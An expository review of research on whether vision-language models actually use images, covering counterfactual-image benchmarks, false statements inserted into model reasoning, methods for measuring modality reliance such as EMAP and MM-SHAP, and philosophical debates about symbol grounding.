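An image can contradict what a model has learned even when the text contains nothing false. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made changes such as adding a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

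All five models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched common knowledge. The 17% average covers seven tasks, including yes/no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, and questions about invented grids, which models could have no prior knowledge of. On the other five tasks, which used altered animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards, average accuracy was 9%.

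The perfect score on the original pictures shows that the models knew the subjects, but it doesn't show that they could count, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without looking at its legs. Some of the altered pictures, such as a Go board with 18 or 20 lines instead of 19, would also be hard to count even without competing knowledge. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

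In controls run by Vo and colleagues, telling the models to answer only from what is visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. The low scores therefore can't come mainly from the models misunderstanding which source to use. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error, though cropping also makes small details easier to see.

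They also tested whether a model can detect a visual detail when it doesn't conflict with prior knowledge. A small version of LLaVA-OneVision had to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and four rectangles from five. It answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged mammals, and its accuracy on the mammals overall was 50%, the same as guessing. Its accuracy on the rectangles was 66%. Prior knowledge about animals made the model less accurate, but it couldn't count rectangles reliably either.

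Better evidence that the extra legs are visible comes from Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts. It got 74% of the animal questions right, while the five large models averaged 2%. Molmo-72B got 90% right when it marked positions.

GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 10% to 61% when the prompt included a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs, along with labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal. This result is more doubtful, because GPT-4.1 could have got many of the answers right without counting. The hint ruled out "four", and one of the examples suggested "five", which is the right answer for every altered mammal in the set.

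### Smaller counts and newer models

*CounterCount* avoids some of these problems. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, with one feature changed between the two, such as a cat with one tail or three. They kept most of the counts small. They tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with four answer options per question. A third study, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), uses five kinds of altered picture, one of which tests counting. The table compares the three studies.

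| Test | Who answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Usual answer given to altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, all tasks | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| *CounterCount* | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
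| *CounterCount* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% | – |
| *CounterCount* | People | 98.9% | 97.5% | – |

In *CounterCount*, the models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. Random miscounting would have spread the errors over the other options too, so this is good evidence of a learned bias. But the effect varies a lot with the subject. Average accuracy was 20% on altered pictures of bugs and 82% on altered pictures of buildings. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 even did better on altered industrial pictures (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

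The bias doesn't seem to come from the wording of the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal", accuracy hardly changed. The models apparently used the image only to recognise the parrot, then gave the number of legs that parrots normally have. This makes "text against image" a slightly misleading description of the conflict. The models may also have learned how many legs to expect from pictures in the training data as well as from text.

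The usual answer may sometimes be reasonable, since someone who sees three legs on a dog in a photograph may assume that the fourth is hidden. Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the pictures with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added. Assuming that a part is hidden could explain some of this difference, although the researchers checked that the edited areas were fully visible. It can't explain why a model would give the usual count when something was added, such as one tail for a cat with three.

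The comparison somewhat favors people. Each human answer is a majority vote of 25 annotators, who had all first passed a test in which six of ten pictures had unusual counts, so they knew to expect such pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues removed most of this advantage by warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw, but the gap narrowed very little, with the models' average accuracy rising from 49.5% to 53.8%.

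### False statements in a model's own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an early misreading of the picture can affect everything that follows. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) tested whether models use the picture to correct such a mistake. The researchers inserted one false sentence at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one example, the sentence described a black cap as red. Kimi-VL-A3B answered "black" without the sentence and "red" with it, although the picture was available throughout.

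The test has 3,000 questions, split equally among photographs, charts and mathematical problems shown as images of a page. The ten models all have open weights and between 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, Lyu and colleagues counted only the questions it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. This rules out most cases in which the model couldn't see the detail or solve the problem. When the inserted sentence was a neutral one about examining the image, average accuracy on these questions was 94% to 96%, so inserting a sentence did little by itself to reduce accuracy.

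They then replaced the picture with text containing the same fact and inserted the same false sentence. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly on questions they could solve with either kind of evidence.

| Task | Evidence given as text | Recovery with the picture | Recovery with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Description of the scene | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | Data table | 69% | 79% |
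| Mathematics | Original wording of the problem | 78% | 87% |

Because every question appears in both forms, a McNemar test can compare them. It uses only the questions on which the outcomes differ. If a model recovers only with text on *b* questions and only with the picture on *c*, then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

Ten models and three tasks give 30 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% level one or two would appear significant by chance even if the form of the evidence made no difference. The strict Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 30 and so requires a *z* of about 3.1. On photographs, nine models recovered significantly more often with text. Their leads of 14 to 68 points, on at least 471 questions each, imply a *z* above 7 even under the least favourable assumptions, so they would easily pass. Five models did significantly better with text on charts and five on mathematics,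 but several of those leads are only 5 to 9 points and are less secure.

The large gap on photographs doesn't necessarily mean that models trust text more than pictures. A scene description that calls the cap black directly contradicts the false sentence, whereas with a photograph the model has to look at the cap again and name its colour. The description also leaves out most of what the photograph shows. The mathematical problems allow a closer comparison because the picture and the text contain the same words and symbols, and there the average gap was only 9 points. But the models also recovered more often on these problems when given the picture, which left less room for a gap.

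It is reasonable for a model to build on its own earlier statements about a picture, because they are usually true. Without any inserted sentence, the ten models answered 82% of the photograph questions correctly. But average recovery was only 47.5% even on photograph questions that a model had answered correctly with a probability above 99%. Poor vision can't explain the low recovery on those questions, and the false sentence gave the model no new evidence.

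A user's statement differs from one in the reasoning because the user may know something the picture doesn't show or may want the model to assume the statement is true. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence from the reasoning into the user's message, recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B and fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. Gemma's lower score may not reflect poor vision, because the message didn't specify whether to treat the sentence as a claim to check or as a condition of the question. Distinguishing obedience from error would require an instruction that the picture takes priority.

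They did try such a cue for sentences in the reasoning, adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence. Recovery on photographs rose for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. Lyu and colleagues warn that the cue also makes models less likely to accept true statements. Their evidence is convincing for charts, where average accuracy after a true statement fell from 100% to 89%, well below the 96% with a neutral sentence. For photographs it fell only to about 97.5%. Accuracy started at 100% because of how they selected the questions, so almost any change to the prompt would lower it a little.

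Training worked better here too. The researchers fine-tuned two models on examples of checking a false statement against the picture and correcting it. Overall recovery rose from 61% to 88% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70% to 85% for MiMo-VL-7B. Training on the same questions with true statements gave only 70% for InternVL and 59% for MiMo-VL, so the gain came from the examples of correction, not just from more practice. The models also recovered more often when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", a wording they hadn't seen in training.

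### Have stronger models reduced the effect?

Newer models have made some progress, but it's uneven. On Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, GPT-5 scored 30.7%, compared with 20.3% for the best of the original five models. More than half of that lead came from counting chess pieces, where GPT-5 scored 84.7%, but it scored 4.8% on animals. Grok 4 scored 17.7% overall, no better than the older models.

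In *CounterCount*, the two best open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, got 64.6% and 62.1% of the altered pictures right, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Larger models did better within most families, but not in Gemma 3. In Lyu and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of the photograph questions, but Qwen3.6-35B on only 59%, fewer than the 65% for the older Qwen3-VL-30B. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) describes models as relying on the image or the text depending on the task, which fits these mixed results better than a general preference for text.

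*C³PO* (2026), which tests conflicts among text, images, audio and video, found that people still do much better than leading models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A Gemini model generated the test items, which may have given Gemini an advantage, so the true gap could be larger.

Most of the *CounterCount* results come from models with reasoning switched off. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4 models, average accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. Tools for cropping and enlarging the pictures may help more. In Vo and colleagues' study, o4-mini was right 52% of the time when it used them, but it did so for only 30% of the questions. It chose when to use them, so those questions may also have been easier. Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna is its maker's most capable model, so their scores without reasoning or tools probably understate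 what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

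## Measuring reliance on the image inside the model

Accuracy-based measures detect an effect of the image only when it changes whether the answer is right. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) object to them for this reason in *MM-SHAP*. For example, suppose a model is asked to count the legs of a five-legged puma in a picture. If it answers "four", it is wrong, and it may well be wrong without the picture too. Its accuracy would then be the same in both cases, even though it may have needed the picture to recognise the puma.

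Accuracy can also fail to show that a model used the image correctly. Suppose a model must judge whether a caption that mentions a cat fits a picture of a dog. The model compares them and correctly rejects the caption. If researchers delete the picture, the model will probably still reject the caption, so its accuracy won't change.

Comparing two models is no more reliable. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, argue that when a network that can combine words and pictures in complicated ways beats a simpler one, this is rather indirect evidence that the combination helped, because small differences often come from random seeds or from how carefully each model was tuned. They propose a test that needs only one trained model.

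### The best sum of a text part and an image part

Hessel and Lee's method, EMAP, replaces a model's scores with the closest scores that one could get by adding a text part to an image part. Let *f*(*t*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) be the model's score for text *i* with image *j*, in a set of *N* texts and their *N* images. The additive version is

*f̂*(*t*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *f*(*t*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) + (1/*N*) Σⱼ *f*(*t*ⱼ, *v*ᵢ) − (1/*N*²) Σⱼ Σₖ *f*(*t*ⱼ, *v*ₖ).

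The first term is the text's average score over all the images, and the second is the image's average score over all the texts. Both contain the overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text part and an image part has a smaller squared error.

Suppose a model gives a caption and a picture a score of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

| | Picture of a dog | Picture of a cat | Average |
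|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "A cat" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The additive version gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 in all four cells, so it doesn't distinguish a match from a mismatch. All the variation in the original scores came from interaction, meaning that the picture's effect depended on the text. If the four scores had been 0, 1, 1 and 2, the additive version would have reproduced them exactly.

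Hessel and Lee applied the method to LXMERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on the balanced version of VQA that Goyal and colleagues built, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, a similar dataset. Text-only models score 44.3% and 41.1% on these datasets, so LXMERT without interaction did no better than models given no pictures.

The results were very different for seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or predicting which of two Reddit posts was more popular. In six of them, the additive version scored within 0.4 points of the best model. On one set of tweets, a model that could use interactions scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a purely additive one. It still scored 80.7% after EMAP had removed all interaction, so almost none of its lead depended on interaction, although most researchers would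 have taken the lead as evidence that it did.

The models may still have used the pictures, because an additive model has an image part too, and it can even resolve an ambiguous word. Suppose "He is holding a bat" adds 2 points each to *batte* and *chauve-souris*, and a picture of the animal adds 1 point to *chauve-souris*. The sum picks the right word, and a picture of a baseball bat would make it pick *batte*. A model needs interaction between text and image when the same picture has to support opposite answers to different questions, as with "Is the bat alive?" and "Is the bat made of wood?" A large fall under EMAP is therefore good evidence that a model combines text and image, but an unchanged score is little evidence of whether it uses the image.

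The method also requires scoring every text with every image. Even the samples of 500 examples that Hessel and Lee used give 250,000 combinations, nearly all mismatched. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, criticise existing measures of interaction for handling only two kinds of input and relying on labelled data.

### Dividing the credit between words and image patches

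Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words and the image patches, and the payout is the model's output, such as the probability of its answer. Imagine hiding the whole input and then revealing the pieces one at a time in random order. Each piece changes the output by some amount when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

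*φ*ⱼ = average of [output(*S* and *j*) − output(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of pieces already visible when piece *j* appears. A piece that never changes the output gets zero. Because the number of possible sets doubles with every added piece, Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample.

Their measure, MM-SHAP, then adds up the sizes of the values, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

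image share = Σ|*φ*| over patches / (Σ|*φ*| over patches + Σ|*φ*| over words).

The text share is the rest. They chose the patch size so that the picture and the text had similar numbers of pieces.

They tested LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF on VALSE, a benchmark in which a model has to distinguish a correct caption from one with an altered phrase. The average text share was 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56.0% and 62.4% for the ALBEF versions. These differences contradicted earlier studies, in which all the models had seemed to favour the same input.

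*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended the measure to four text-generating models, each with 7 billion parameters. The table shows each model's text share on 100 VQA questions and its accuracy at judging whether VALSE sentences match their pictures, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Text share, VQA | Accuracy, VALSE |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 50% |
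| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 56% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 59% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 76% |

BakLLaVA rejected every VALSE sentence regardless of the picture, while mPLUG-Owl3 got three quarters of them right. Yet their text shares on VQA differ by only 2 points. The VALSE results and these text shares come from different tasks, but every model's text share was at least 85% on the other tasks too, so mPLUG-Owl3 did well with an image share of at most 15%.

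A small share can decide an answer. In an invented example, the sentence "He is holding a bat" is one piece of the input and a picture of the animal is another.

| What the model receives | *chauve-souris* | *batte* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Picture only | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence only | 45% | 55% |
| Both | 55% | 45% |

For the probability of *chauve-souris*, the sentence contributes 45 points if it is added first and 55 if it is added second, an average of 50. The picture contributes 0 if added first and 10 if added second, an average of 5. The image share is therefore 5/55, or 9%, even though the picture changed the translation from the wrong word to the right one. The sentence's share is so large because the model has nothing to translate without it.

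LXMERT's accuracy on VQA falls to 31% without the picture and 8% without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that this difference reflects the task more than the model, since the question shows what kind of answer to give. The same objection applies to their own text shares and to any other comparison of the two inputs.

A large image share doesn't show that a model uses the image well, either. One ALBEF version, fine-tuned for VQA, gave the same answer for nearly every caption in a matching test, whether the caption was right or random, yet its image share was about 36%. MM-SHAP ignores signs, so two patches that push the output by 0.3 in opposite directions count as 0.6, although their combined effect is zero.

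In the later study, the image share was higher when the models explained their answers than when they gave the answers. The text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, and by more when the reasoning came before the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank see this as a sign of inconsistency, but the difference may arise only because an explanation usually describes the picture, while an answer may be just "yes". The higher image share didn't produce better answers, and all the models except mPLUG-Owl3 became significantly less accurate when they reasoned first.

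### Hiding the part of the picture that matches a word

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, measured how much harder a word becomes to predict when the part of the photograph it describes is missing. They used 1,000 photographs, each with five captions whose phrases people had linked to regions of the photograph. For a photograph of a girl playing tennis, they hid the word "girl" in the caption and had the model predict it when given the full photograph, the photograph without the regions showing the girl, or no photograph. They measured difficulty by the loss, −log₂ of the probability that the model gave the hidden word, so a higher loss means a harder prediction.

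All five models, including LXMERT and others of its generation, did best with the full image. Removing it entirely raised the loss by up to 25%. Removing only the regions that matched the text had a much smaller effect, partly because overlapping regions still showed part of what had been removed. When the researchers removed the overlapping regions more strictly, the loss rose further. The rest of the image can also help, since a tennis court, for example, makes some words more likely.

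A text-only model trained on similar captions had a loss of 5.39 bits. The five models had a lower loss than this with pictures and a higher loss without them. Some of the 25% therefore comes from the models performing poorly when the picture is missing. Similarly, wrong pictures hurt the performance of Caglayan and colleagues' DIRECT more than right ones had helped it.

The reverse test hid a region of the image and had the model predict the kind of object there. Deleting the matching phrase from the caption raised the loss by only 0.5% to 3%, and deleting the whole caption raised it by 1% to 10%. These models relied on the image to predict words far more than they relied on the caption to predict objects.

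Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott suspect that the training labels cause the asymmetry. An object detector produced these labels, and where the researchers could check, its first choice agreed with the noun in the caption only 38% of the time. A caption that says "girl" is little help in predicting a label that is often wrong. Changing the training loss, the starting weights or the masking made no difference, so the labels remain a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't retrain a model on clean labels. The asymmetry matters little for disambiguation, because a translator only needs to use the picture to choose the word.

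### The loss with and without the image

*VisNec* applies a similar measure to the examples used to train vision-language models. For an instruction *t*, a picture *v* and a target answer *y*, the score is

loss(*y* | *t*) − loss(*y* | *t*, *v*).

The researchers get the first loss by blocking all attention to the picture and leaving everything else in the model unchanged. A positive score means the picture made the answer more probable. One example, with requests to describe regions given only by their coordinates, scores 3.47. If this is an average per token in natural logarithms, the picture made a typical token about 32 times more probable. An example with questions such as "Is the cow's horn large or small?" scores 0.21. Another, whose answer gives the location of a happy woman although the picture contains no woman, scores −1.21.

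The researchers discarded examples with scores of zero or below, grouped the rest by question type and kept the highest-scoring ones from each group. LLaVA-1.5 trained on this 15% of a set of 665,000 examples reached 100.2% of its performance when trained on the full set, averaged over ten benchmarks. This isn't direct evidence that the model relied more on images, since benchmark scores can include many answers that a model could give without them.

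As with a blind baseline, a low score may only mean that the model guessed right. A good example can also get a negative score. If a model recognises a puma and becomes more confident that it has four legs, a picture of a five-legged puma will lower the probability of the correct answer, "five". The filter would then remove an example that could help train the model to use the image.

### Visual information that doesn't reach the answer

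When an answer is wrong, the model may still contain the information it needed. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested this on simple drawings, such as two circles that may or may not overlap, by training a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the image features of two small open models. The features contained enough information to solve the tasks both before and after the layer that passes them to the language model, but the models' answers were often wrong.

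*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six tasks. Three show a point in one picture and four candidate points, A to D, in another. The model has to pick the candidate that marks the same part of an object (semantic correspondence), the same point in the scene under different light or from another angle (low-level matching), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). In the other three, the model judges which of two objects is closer, which of two paintings matches the style of a third, or which picture shows a different object from the rest.

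They tested four image encoders, each connected to the language model Vicuna. For most tasks, they read an answer directly from the encoder by comparing its features for the points or pictures and choosing the most similar. Only the depth task required a small trained component. These results are for DINOv2, the best encoder on five of the six tasks.

| Task | Read from the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
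|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Object affordance | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On the three matching tasks, where random guessing gives 25% accuracy, the full model did no better than chance. It also picked the letters A to D in roughly the same proportions with real images as with blank ones.

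Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. They applied the same readout to the image features at every layer of the language model, and it mostly kept working, apart from sharp drops in the last layer on some tasks. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt hardly helped, so the wording wasn't the main problem. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting layer or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, training 16.7 million parameters each time. Tuning the language model helped most on most tasks and removed much of the preference for particular answer letters. On a scale where 0 means the model chose each letter exactly as often as it was correct, the mismatch on semantic correspondence fell from 0.34 to 0.08, whereas tuning either of the other parts raised it to 0.39. They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck.

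The evidence that the models leave information unused is strong, but the comparison favours the encoder. The researchers gave the readout the exact positions of the points and the right procedure for each task, while the full model had to find the dots, read their labels and work out what to compare. Tuning the language model increased its attention to the dots and labels, which suggests that finding them was part of the difficulty. The training was also unusual, because the encoder and Vicuna stayed fixed and only the connecting layer learned from pictures and text together. But three widely used models of the time, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, showed the same kind of drop, so the training can't be the whole explanation.

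*DepthLM*, a later paper, provides similar evidence for depth. It showed that vision-language models could match specialised vision models at estimating distances after ordinary fine-tuning on text answers, with no change to the architecture. The paper found that one of the two main obstacles was showing the model which pixel a question refers to, and solved this by marking the pixel in the image.

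### What the language model can read from the image

Other work suggests that the language model is more capable. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of the self-attention in three models with CLIP encoders. Self-attention is the mechanism through which image patches and words exchange information. When this left the image features with less context from the rest of the picture, the language model largely made up for the loss. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also found that the language model refines the information it receives from the image. Information about which patches belong to which object built up over the first two-thirds of its layers, then dropped steeply.

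The language model may help or hinder the use of image features, depending on whether the relevant detail has a name. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match points, shapes and faces much better when they can attach a familiar label to them, even when the image features contain enough information in both cases. The paper describes this as a learned shortcut rather than a fundamental limit. The tasks in Fu and colleagues' *Hidden in plain sight* mostly depend on details without obvious names, such as one spot on a wall. Ambiguous words are an easier case, because the two things "bat" can mean, the animal and the baseball bat, both have names. The failures in *Hidden in plain sight* therefore probably overstate how often a model misses evidence in the image about what a word means.

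A model that can name an object in a picture may still fail to recall facts about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues note that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they are built on. They argue that answering a factual question about something in a picture takes two steps, recognising the thing and then recalling the fact.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) shows that current models can have visual evidence without fully using it. The method identifies the image regions that a model's deep layers attend to, then masks parts of the image to make those regions stand out. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training. Because the mask adds no visual information, the gain must come from better use of information the model already had.

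Attention weights alone would be a poor measure of reliance on the image. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that models store information about the whole image in the internal vectors for the words of the request, such as "describe the image". A later layer that attends mainly to those words may still be using information from the image.

### Comparing the measures with behaviour

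LXMERT is useful for comparison because researchers have applied nearly all the older measures to it.

| Measure | Task | Result for LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the picture | VQA | Accuracy of 31%, down from 72.5% |
| Swap in a random picture or question | VQA | Reliance score of 32.5 for the picture, 41.6 for the question |
| Additive projection | VQA | Accuracy of 40.5%, down from 70.3% |
| MM-SHAP | VQA | Image share of 48.5% |
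| MM-SHAP | VALSE | Image share of 58.1% |
| Delete the caption | Predicting hidden objects | Loss up by about 1% |

The measures all show that LXMERT used pictures to answer questions, but they differ on whether pictures or words mattered more. Itai Gat and colleagues, who devised the swap score in 2021, concluded that text mattered more. Parcalabescu and Frank disagree and side with Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, citing the image share on VALSE. But on VQA, the task that the swap score covers, their own measure attributes slightly more to text. There may be no general answer, since the balance changes with the task and with what replaces the missing input.

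The internal evidence and behavioural tests agree better on the narrower point that a picture can affect a model without changing its answer. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues had already shown this for VGAMT's rankings on CoMMuTE. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap between the information in a model and its answers. When text and image conflicted, models also often followed a false sentence about a detail they could otherwise see.

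The methods give different results when a probe succeeds and the model fails. A successful probe shows that a researcher can extract the information, but the model's answer may not depend on it. Wu and colleagues' closed gates are a rare case in which an internal number is enough to determine whether the model relies on the image. In most models, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

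None of these studies did this for sentences with two readings. A suitable experiment would have a model translate "He is holding a bat" into French with a picture of the animal, then replace the internal vectors for the image, at one layer, with those from a run with a picture of a baseball bat. If the translation changed from *chauve-souris* to *batte*, it would depend on the image vectors at that layer. If replacing the vectors changed the translation at early layers but not at later ones, the model would already have passed the relevant information to the vectors for the words by those later layers.

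## What the results allow one to say about grounding and understanding

Replacing the image vectors could show that a translation depends on the picture. Whether such a result would also show that the model connects the word "bat" with bats, or that it understands the sentence, depends partly on what gives words their meaning, and philosophers and linguists disagree about that.

### Four views of what images contribute

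In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad argues that a computer that handles only symbols is in the same position, so any meaning we find in its output comes from our heads. For the symbols to mean something to the system itself, some of them must be connected to something other than symbols.

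His proposed solution starts with the senses. Internal copies of what reaches the eye let a system tell two horses apart. Detectors learned from examples pick out the features horses share, so the system can name a horse when it sees one. It can then combine names. For example, someone who knows horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "horse with stripes".

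Harnad therefore thinks a system needs sensory input, but he does not think a camera would be enough. An internal copy of a scene does not mean "horse" any more than the image in a camera does. Names that a system attaches to things are "an inert taxonomy" until the system can combine them into statements. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with GPT-4, he distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words.

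Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as recovering that intent. They argue that a system can't learn this relation from text alone. To illustrate, they imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. But when one islander explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to.

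Bender and Koller also consider a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which text goes with which photograph. If asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, the model would have no way to connect the question with the picture. They accept that a system trained on texts paired with pictures could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out grounding in models trained on captioned pictures. They are cautious about passive exposure, though, at least for children. They cite a report that Dutch-speaking children didn't learn German from watching German television, even though the speech came with pictures.

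In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. They can also imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house, so the stamps they have seen can't fix the word's meaning. The meaning depends instead on how "stamp" relates to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and a model can learn much of this from text.

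On this view, pictures enrich meaning but don't create it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which added to a concept people already had. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it has other parts of the word's meaning. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that working out what a model's words mean requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data and architecture can't show this.

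In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final journal version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply Harnad's question to language models. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and things in the world, answers the question. Linking the vector for "dog" to the vector for a picture of a dog connects one internal representation to another, but doesn't explain how either comes to be about dogs.

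They set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected that state because it carries that information. Text can meet the first condition because its authors live in the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Fine-tuning a chatbot to give accurate answers can meet the second condition.

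Images are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. The 2023 version argues that CLIP lacks such grounding because nothing in learning to match pictures with captions would give it the function of being right about the world. It treats such grounding as more plausible in models like GPT-4 that can learn tasks from examples in a prompt.

This seems too strict a judgment of CLIP. A caption usually fits a photograph because of what was in front of the camera, so the training could well favour internal states that track dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model trained only to predict moves in a board game may come to represent the board. They find this most plausible in domains with fixed rules, but it isn't clear why training on captioned photographs couldn't have a similar effect.

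The debate remains open. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is unsolved. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### A model that accepts images may still ignore them

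Coelho Mollo and Millière object to the common claim that multimodal models are grounded by definition. The translation experiments support their objection. Wu and colleagues' gated model received a photograph with every caption, but after training its gate let through almost no visual information. A high score on a visual benchmark doesn't support the claim either, because current models can answer many of the questions without the pictures.

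None of the four views supports the claim as a general rule. Harnad holds that adding a camera doesn't solve the problem. Bender and Koller hold that photographs help only if something connects them with the text. Piantadosi and Hill's warning against inferring meaning from an architecture also applies to image encoders.

If a model's training rewarded it for using pictures, and its answers follow the pictures in new examples, it is reasonable to claim that it has learned some connection between words and pictures, but only for the kinds of words researchers have tested. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of bat may have learned nothing from pictures about the word "treaty". As Piantadosi and Hill point out, a treaty remains valid even if someone destroys the paper it is written on.

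### An answer that ignores the image may still come from a grounded model

The opposite inference is also common. Asadi and colleagues write that systems whose outputs don't change meaningfully when the image is removed are "by definition" not grounding their reasoning in it. This is reasonable if grounding only means that those answers depended on the image, but it doesn't follow that the model's words lack a connection to the world.

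One reason is that the text may have been enough. Suppose only 2% of captions are vision-needed, and a model changes its translation for exactly those captions when someone swaps in a picture of the other reading. For a caption chosen at random, the probability of an unchanged translation is 98%. For a model that ignores every picture, it is 100%. The likelihood ratio is

1.00 / 0.98 ≈ 1.02,

so a single unchanged translation is almost no evidence that the model ignores pictures. Over 1,000 captions the first model would change about 20 translations and the second none, but a researcher would have to look for those 20.

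A model may also have learned a connection between language and images that it doesn't need for a particular answer, just as someone who has seen many bats can talk about them without looking at one. Wu and colleagues' Imagination architecture, for example, uses pictures only in training, where it links them to sentences. Swapping pictures at test time therefore can't affect its translations. The swap test can't settle whether this link amounts to grounding, because that depends on which of the four views is right.

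Training on text alone can produce representations that correspond to those learned from images. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2023 study by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, which compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. The researchers could map the internal vectors of one kind of model onto those of the other, and the fit improved as the models got larger. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that such a mapping isn't enough for reference, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things. Still, a model that has never received a picture may already have much of the structure that pictures would provide.

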